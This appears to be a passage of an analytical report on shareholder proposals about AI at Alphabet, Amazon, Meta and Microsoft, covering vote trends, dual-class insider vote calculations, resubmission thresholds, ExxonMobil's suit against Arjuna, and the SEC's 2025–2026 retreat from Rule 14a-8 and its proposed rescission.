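Glass Lewis reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The 2024 figure looks too high. Alphabet's three AI proposals averaged 14.5% that year, and Cavé and colleagues found that only the proposals at Apple, Netflix and Warner Bros. exceeded 20%. Both accounts can be right only if Glass Lewis counted different proposals or measured support differently, and it does include proposals that relate to AI only indirectly.

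Similar requests at the same company are a better guide. Between 2024 and 2026, support at Alphabet fell from 17.6% to 9.3% for a report on misinformation, and from 7.4% to 3.7% for AI oversight in a committee charter. Support roughly halved in both cases, though the comparison is imprecise because the filers and wording changed. Proposals repeated from 2025 to 2026 lost little support. The training-data request got almost the same support at Alphabet in both years and rose from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. Most of the real decline therefore probably came between the 2024 and 2025 seasons.

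Much of the later fall in average support is explained by a change in the topics of the proposals. In 2026, a proposal for Amazon to form a worker-oriented advisory council on AI won 0.001% of the vote, and one on Alphabet's water use and AI won 1.5%. Glass Lewis says the number of AI proposals reached double digits. If there were exactly ten, leaving out these two would raise the average from 7.6% to 9.3%, close to the 2025 level.

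Better disclosure by companies may explain the votes on some proposals. It was Glass Lewis's main reason for opposing Trillium on climate, and the advisers had already cited it at Microsoft in 2023. It explains less about the charter votes, because those proposals did not ask for a report. Alphabet's new risk committee may have reassured some shareholders in 2026. Glass Lewis also suggests that investors worried about overloading audit committees.

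Adviser opposition fits the timing better, at least at Alphabet, where Glass Lewis backed every AI proposal in 2024 and only some in 2025. But its advice tracked the earlier results only weakly, so adviser opposition is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

Executive Order 14366 and ISS's new policy came after the 2025 votes, so neither can have caused the main fall in support. Political pressure on ESG investing had begun well before then and may have made large asset managers more cautious, but we cannot tell from vote totals whether they became more cautious or changed their opinions. Shareholders did not turn to conservative proposals instead. At Alphabet in 2026, those on viewpoint diversity and content moderation each won about 0.2% of the vote.

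### How little a large coalition adds

For the 2026 meeting, Zevin Asset Management asked Alphabet to report on how gaps in its data governance could let governments use its products for surveillance, censorship and targeting. Nolan (2026) reported in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that more than 40 investors managing $1.15 trillion backed the proposal. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, also backed it. The proposal won 6.0% of the vote.

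Investors' votes at Alphabet's meeting depend on the Alphabet shares they hold, regardless of how much money they manage elsewhere. The coalition held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's stock, or 0.05% of a company worth $4.4 trillion. Norway's fund held more, with 1.29% of the company in spring 2025 according to Glass Lewis. That stake would carry at most about 157 million votes, or 1.3% of those cast for or against the proposal, and probably fewer because some of Alphabet's shares carry no votes.

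The largest index-fund managers have a lot of voting power. Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* shows that BlackRock and Vanguard together held 909 million voting shares in April 2024. Trillium's charter proposal received 935 million votes from all shareholders combined.

### Counting without the insiders

Alphabet has dual-class shares. Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares, which insiders mostly hold, have ten, and Class C shares have none. Campaigners therefore often publish "independent support", an estimate of the result without insiders' votes. Alphabet does not publish votes by share class, so the estimate usually assumes that insiders cast all their votes and voted as the board recommended.

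In 2024 shareholders cast about 12,652 million votes on each AI proposal, counting abstentions. The misinformation proposal received 2,222.5 million votes in favor and Trillium's received 934.9 million. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, held 752.5 million Class B shares, which carry 7,525 million votes. Excluding 34 million abstentions, the misinformation proposal received 12,618 million votes for and against. Subtracting the founders' votes leaves 5,093 million, and the votes in favor equal 43.6% of that total. The table repeats the calculation for wider groups of insiders.

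| Votes removed | Trillium's charter proposal | Misinformation proposal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 17.6% |
| The two founders' | 18.3% | 43.6% |
| All directors' and executive officers' | 19.2% | 45.7% |
| All Class B | 23.6% | 56.3% |

Whether most outside shareholders wanted the misinformation report therefore depends on who counts as an insider. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) reports 45.7%, which matches the third row. Open MIC says it excluded the founders and a small group of other insiders. Keeping abstentions in the total would lower the estimates by up to half a percentage point.

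Removing all Class B votes gives the proposal a majority but probably overstates outside support. About 92 million Class B shares belonged to people who were neither directors nor executives, including 54 million held by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The calculation assumes that these holders all voted against the proposal. If some did not vote, or voted in favor, support among Class A shareholders was lower than 56.3%.

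The choice of method matters less for Trillium, because support for its charter proposal stays below a quarter in every row. The founders' votes made support look lower than it was among other shareholders, but most of them also opposed the proposal. The 2026 climate proposal received 7.4% at Alphabet and 18.4% at Amazon, which has no such super-voting shares. Without Class B votes, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* puts support at Alphabet at 22.6%.

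Open MIC gives two figures for independent support in the misinformation vote at Meta: 56.3% in its press release and 53.6% on its campaign page. Both are majorities. One is probably a typing error, since the digits are the same in a different order.

### Which proposals can return

The founders' votes also affect whether a proposal can be resubmitted. The SEC (2020) raised Rule 14a-8's resubmission thresholds from 3%, 6% and 10% support to the current 5%, 15% and 25% for proposals voted on once, twice, and three or more times in five years. Only the latest result counts, excluding abstentions, and only if the vote took place within the previous three calendar years.

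Trillium's climate proposal won 8.2% of the vote in 2025, which cleared the 5% threshold and let it return in 2026. In that second vote, it needed 15% to return again and won 7.4%. Alphabet may therefore exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject from its meetings through 2029, if the rule doesn't change. Under the thresholds before 2020, 7.4% would have been enough. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* wrongly concludes that the proposal can return in 2027, because it says the 15% threshold applies after three years rather than after two votes.

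SHARE's charter proposal received 3.7%, below even the lowest threshold for resubmission. The training-data proposal received 12.3% on its second vote, short of the 15% required. Trillium's algorithm request had cleared 15% in 2023, on its second vote, but it would have needed 25% on a third vote to be resubmitted.

Such thresholds are much harder to meet at Alphabet than at a company with one vote per share. Based on the 2024 figures, if all directors and executive officers vote against a proposal, it needs about 39% of the remaining votes to reach 15% overall and about 65% to reach 25%.

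## Objections to the activism, and the move to end the federal rule

### The case against the proposals

Companies most often reply that they already publish what the proposal asks for. Alphabet's board gave Trillium this reply about climate, and Microsoft's board gave it to Arjuna about misinformation. The filers respond that these disclosures are too general to answer their specific questions. A company may leave a proposal off the ballot if it has already substantially carried it out, but a board that makes this argument only in its proxy statement doesn't have to prove it.

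Companies also object to very different requests as micromanagement. Apple made this objection to the AFL-CIO's proposal for a report on AI, but SEC staff disagreed. *Amazon Shareholder Proposals* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reported that Amazon made it in 2026 against a request for a report on lobbying by James McRitchie, an individual investor who files many proposals, and against a conservative request from an Oklahoma state endowment. Investors reply that they ask for information and leave the decisions to management. That is true of most AI proposals, but Trillium's 2024 request told Alphabet's directors how to divide up their work.

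Every shareholder bears the cost of a proposal, including those who vote against it. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), which sets out arguments for keeping the rule, reports that the SEC puts this cost at roughly $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie replies that a proposal takes up about a page in a document the company sends anyway. That sum is about one ninety-millionth of Alphabet's 2026 value of $4.4 trillion, but it is a more serious expense for a small listed company.

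Business groups care more about motives. Mike Flood, a senior vice president at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said in *U.S. Chamber Welcomes SEC's Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal Rulemaking* (2026) that "special interests have exploited Rule 14a-8" for their own purposes, at the expense of companies and their shareholders. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins made a similar point in October 2025, when he said that environmental and social proposals had politicized shareholder meetings and often concerned matters "not material to the company's business", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). SHARE dismissed this as an old complaint of corporate lobbyists, which does not answer the objection.

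McRitchie offers evidence instead, citing research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe that links passing a governance proposal to a 1.3% abnormal return, a gain beyond what the market's movement would predict. But the research cannot show that the AI proposals raise returns, because they have failed and many concern social or environmental harm rather than governance. How far the objection applies depends on the filer's argument. Lawsuits over training data cost the company money directly, whereas Arjuna's warning about disinformation and democracy was largely about investors' other holdings.

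Atkins also objects that people with very small stakes set the agenda, which he has called the "tyranny of the minority". He told a conference that one individual was behind about 41% of the proposals voted on in the 2025–2026 season, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority (Katz, Tetelbaum and Braswell, 2026, *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*). The description fits John Chevedden, a Californian who files mainly on voting rules and other governance matters, so these figures are weak evidence about the AI filers.

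*Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, by Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues, gives the investors' answer. The Shareholder Rights Group, an association of filers that includes Trillium, submitted it jointly with the New York State comptroller and the heads of ICCR and other investor groups. The petition argues that the ownership thresholds already require a genuine and lasting stake, and that the resubmission thresholds keep proposals with little support from returning year after year. Someone with $2,000 of Alphabet shares can put a proposal to a vote of all its shareholders, but it can pass only with the support of investors who hold far more.

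### ExxonMobil's lawsuit against Arjuna

ExxonMobil took stronger action against the filers of a climate proposal than any company had taken against the AI filers. For its 2024 meeting, Arjuna Capital and the Dutch shareholder group Follow This asked the company to cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster, including those from customers burning its fuel. In January 2024, ExxonMobil sued both filers in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, instead of sending the SEC a no-action request. It asked the judge to declare that it could leave the proposal out.

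ExxonMobil argued that the proposal interfered with its ordinary business and had received too little support in the past to be resubmitted. The second argument was plausible, because a similar proposal had won about 10.5% of the vote in 2023, short of the 15% required for resubmission after a second vote. ExxonMobil also accused the filers of buying shares to shrink its business rather than to profit from it. The Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, filed a brief supporting ExxonMobil.

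Arjuna and Follow This withdrew the proposal within two weeks and promised not to submit it again, but ExxonMobil kept suing. In May, Judge Mark Pittman dismissed the claims against Follow This because the court had no jurisdiction over the Dutch group. He let the case against Arjuna continue, since its promise left it free to file something similar later. Arjuna then promised never again to file a proposal at ExxonMobil on greenhouse gases or climate change, and in June the judge dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether ExxonMobil could have excluded the original proposal. Arjuna's second promise gave ExxonMobil more than a court victory would have, because a ruling on one proposal would not have barred Arjuna from the whole subject.

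Some large investors objected to the lawsuit. CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, voted against all of ExxonMobil's directors that May, though shareholders re-elected every one of them.

Some evidence suggests that the lawsuit deterred other filers. ExxonMobil's 2025 ballot had no shareholder proposals. Follow This paused its climate proposals at oil companies that year, but it blamed weak support from investors. In February 2025, SEC staff also made it easier for companies to exclude proposals, after many filing deadlines but in time to affect the ballots. Arjuna itself filed another AI proposal at Microsoft a month after the case ended. The suit probably most affected small filers considering a climate proposal at ExxonMobil, who now had to allow for the cost of defending themselves in court.

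### Conservative filers

Several conservative groups use Rule 14a-8 too. The most active include the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), the National Center for Public Policy Research, and Bowyer Research, a firm that has filed proposals on behalf of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Their case against ESG resembles the Chamber's. They argue that executives spend shareholders' money on political causes, such as diversity programs and climate targets, and should concentrate on returns.

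Few shareholders have voted with opponents of corporate diversity programs. In early 2025 the National Center for Public Policy Research asked Costco to report on the risks of its diversity programs and asked Apple to consider abolishing its own. About 98% of the votes at Costco and 97% at Apple went against the proposals.

The critics' AI proposals have a different purpose, but some raise concerns close to those of the investors they oppose. Bowyer Research has pressed companies over discrimination against religious and conservative views, including by AI systems. In its requests on algorithms, Trillium had raised a similar concern about racial justice terms in advertising. Both sides want to know how a company's software treats speech, though they worry about different speakers.

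NLPC's proposal on AI training data had much wider appeal. It asked Microsoft, Alphabet and other companies to report on the risks that improper use of outside data to develop and train AI poses to their operations, their finances and the public. The report would also cover the steps taken to reduce those risks and how the company measures whether they work. The proposal closely follows the form of Arjuna's misinformation proposal. It won about 36% of the vote at Microsoft's December 2024 meeting, compared with 21.2% for Arjuna's a year earlier.

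Investors could support this request without sharing NLPC's politics. AI developers train their models on enormous amounts of text and images, often without asking the people who made them or whom they describe. An investor worried about artists' copyright, users' privacy or surveillance by large technology companies could vote for the same report. The financial risk was also easy to see, because *The New York Times* had sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles. NLPC also asked only for disclosure, whereas the National Center had asked Apple to consider ending a policy. Investors' reasons can't be determined from the vote totals, but the gap between 36% and 2% or 3% suggests that many judged the request rather than who filed it.

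Conservative groups therefore also stand to lose if the rule disappears. In 2023 one of them, the National Center, sued the SEC after its staff let the supermarket chain Kroger omit a proposal about discrimination against employees for their political views. The National Association of Manufacturers joined the case and argued that the SEC had no authority to make companies print shareholder proposals at all. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit as moot in 2024 without deciding that question, but two years later the SEC adopted essentially the same position as the manufacturers.

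### The 2026 season without SEC review

The SEC withdrew in stages from reviewing companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. On November 17, 2025, its staff announced that they would not answer these no-action requests for the 2026 season, with one exception. Keel, May and colleagues (2026) report in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that the staff cited the backlog from a long government shutdown. A company still had to notify the SEC and the filer of its reasons for excluding a proposal. If it also stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, the staff would send a letter saying that they did not object, but they would not check whether the company was right.

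The exception covered proposals that are improper under state law. Atkins had suggested the previous month that Delaware law might not give shareholders the right to make advisory proposals. If the staff had agreed, Delaware companies could have excluded nearly every AI proposal discussed here.

Lewis and colleagues object that the no-objection letters contradicted Rule 14a-8, which puts the burden of proof on the company and expects staff to consider the filer's answer. Concern extended beyond campaigners to the International Corporate Governance Network, which is led by investors responsible for more than $90 trillion. Sisson and Neervoort wrote in *Letter in Response to SEC Changes to the Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal Process* that the network was "deeply concerned".

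By February 2026, Amazon had used the new procedure to obtain no-objection letters for seven proposals, none of which reached its ballot in May. Grogan-Fenn reports that the seven proposals covered AI, diversity, human rights, lobbying and plastics, and came from both supporters and opponents of ESG. Other proposals were on the ballot, including the one on climate goals and data centers.

The excluded AI proposal came from the American Baptist Home Mission Societies, a religious investor. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS*, Amazon's lawyer argued that the proposal addressed substantially the same subject as earlier ones. The group's 2024 request for a report on whether Amazon's technology contracts contribute to human rights violations had won 16.8% of the vote. That is enough for a proposal to be resubmitted after two votes but not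 after three, when the threshold is 25%. The outcome therefore depended on which earlier proposals counted as addressing the same subject. SEC staff used to give an opinion on such questions after reading both sides' arguments. In 2026, Amazon could act on its own judgment unless the filer went to court.

SEC review might not have saved all seven proposals. Grogan-Fenn thinks staff might well have accepted the resubmission arguments, and perhaps the micromanagement ones, since in March 2025 they let five companies drop proposals on lobbying. The clearest loss from not having the review was an independent opinion before the vote.

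Some investors targeted the directors instead. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups urged shareholders to vote against four current or former members of Amazon's nominating committee, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The groups blamed the committee for the exclusions and for failing to engage with filers, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* (2026). The asset manager Mirabaud agreed about Jonathan Rubinstein and called the exclusions "a deterioration in shareholder rights". Unlike a proposal, a vote against a director can't specify what investors want to know about AI.

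Across the market, the season was less dramatic than investors had feared. *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) found that companies excluded fewer proposals than before, while lawsuits by filers rose significantly. *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process* (Brady, Breheny and colleagues, 2026) reports that Atkins remarked that "the world did not end" and counted only six such suits.

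Lewis and colleagues count the same six lawsuits and concede that many companies printed proposals they might properly have excluded. They object that companies considered how likely a filer was to sue, which put small shareholders at a disadvantage, and that AI proposals suffered because staff had issued little guidance on so new a subject. The 2024 rulings against Apple and Disney were an exception, and they show how useful such guidance could be to later filers. The petitioners also expect companies to become bolder once the arrangement is permanent. This is plausible, but one season of caution is not enough to test it.

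Trillium had its own dispute that year with the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club over a proposal on greenhouse gas emissions. Trillium (2026) recounts that BJ's sought a no-objection letter, then agreed to print the proposal after talks in which Trillium explained what it could do under the SEC's solicitation rules and the company's bylaws. Trillium was presumably prepared to bring the proposal to the meeting and ask shareholders for their votes itself. Doing so would have cost money, but having the option gave Trillium leverage without a lawsuit.

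On August 14, 2026, the SEC staff stopped responding altogether, ending both the no-objection letters and the exception for state law. Keel and colleagues consider the practical change small, since the letters had never involved a review of the company's reasons. Companies still had to give the SEC and the filer their reasons for excluding each proposal.

### The proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8

A month later, on September 16, the SEC proposed to abolish the rule itself. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026; Release 34-106383, File S7-2026-32) would leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents.

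The legal argument concerns Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets the SEC regulate how companies and others seek shareholders' proxies. SEC chairman Atkins argues in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* (2026) that Congress never authorized the SEC to decide which matters shareholders may vote on, and that this decision belongs to the states. He denies any attempt "to silence shareholders". The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) adds policy reasons, including the claim that the federal rule has held back the development of state law.

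Court precedent on the SEC's authority is mixed. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' voting rights because it regulated corporate governance rather than disclosure or procedure. But in 1947 another appeals court had upheld the SEC's power to make a company, Transamerica, include a shareholder's proposals in its proxy materials. Lewis and colleagues point out that the SEC has repeatedly affirmed its authority since then, and that in 2022 it called the proposal process "a cornerstone of engagement". Rule 14a-8 already lets companies exclude proposals that are improper under state law.

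If the SEC had argued only that the rule was bad policy, a later commission that disagreed could bring it back. But the SEC argues that it never had the power to make the rule, and if a court agrees, only Congress could restore it.

The effect on investors would depend largely on where a company is incorporated. Delaware, where Alphabet and Amazon are incorporated, has no general requirement that companies print shareholders' proposals. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies require a filer to hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, and to seek support from holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Trillium could probably meet the $1 million test at many companies, but soliciting so many shareholders would cost far more than submitting a 500-word proposal.

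The SEC would also amend Rule 14a-4, which governs how management uses the proxies that shareholders send it. At present, management cannot use its discretion to vote those proxies against a proposal missing from the company's ballot if the filer solicits enough shareholders. The amendment would let management do so unless the shareholder ticks a box to refuse. Atkins says this gives shareholders more control because they currently cannot opt out when management has discretion. McRitchie objects that silence would count as consent. Many people leave such boxes blank, so management would probably gain votes, and a threat like the one Trillium appears to have made at BJ's would be much weaker.

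The SEC expects the changes to save about $39.6 million a year. According to McRitchie, the agency puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule, so the estimate can't be used to judge whether shareholders would be better off overall. Such benefits are hard to price, and the studies he cites mostly concern governance. Still, $39.6 million is small relative to the whole US stock market, and even a modest benefit from early warnings could outweigh it.

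As You Sow (2026) condemned the plan to repeal the rule on September 1, before the plan was published, and said the rule guarantees investors a way to reach one another through the ballot. ICCR's chief executive, Josh Zinner, had signed the July petition, which predicted that repeal would bring more lawsuits and more votes against directors. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability, urged the SEC to withdraw the proposal in November. Andrew Behar, the head of As You Sow, had warned that the SEC's reasoning for the separate repeal of its climate disclosure rule could also block required disclosure of AI risks. If both repeals stand, investors and regulators could each lose a way to get this information from companies.

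The comment file for the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists a submission from Trillium's Jonas Kron on September 20, four days after the announcement, and one from ICCR on September 23. Comments closed on November 20.

McRitchie wants Congress to hold hearings and, if necessary, overturn the repeal or pass a law establishing a right to file proposals. Either measure would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and President Trump had ordered the SEC to reconsider the rule. By the start of December 2026, the SEC had not taken a final vote. Filing deadlines for many spring meetings were weeks away, and investors did not know whether companies would still have to print their proposals.
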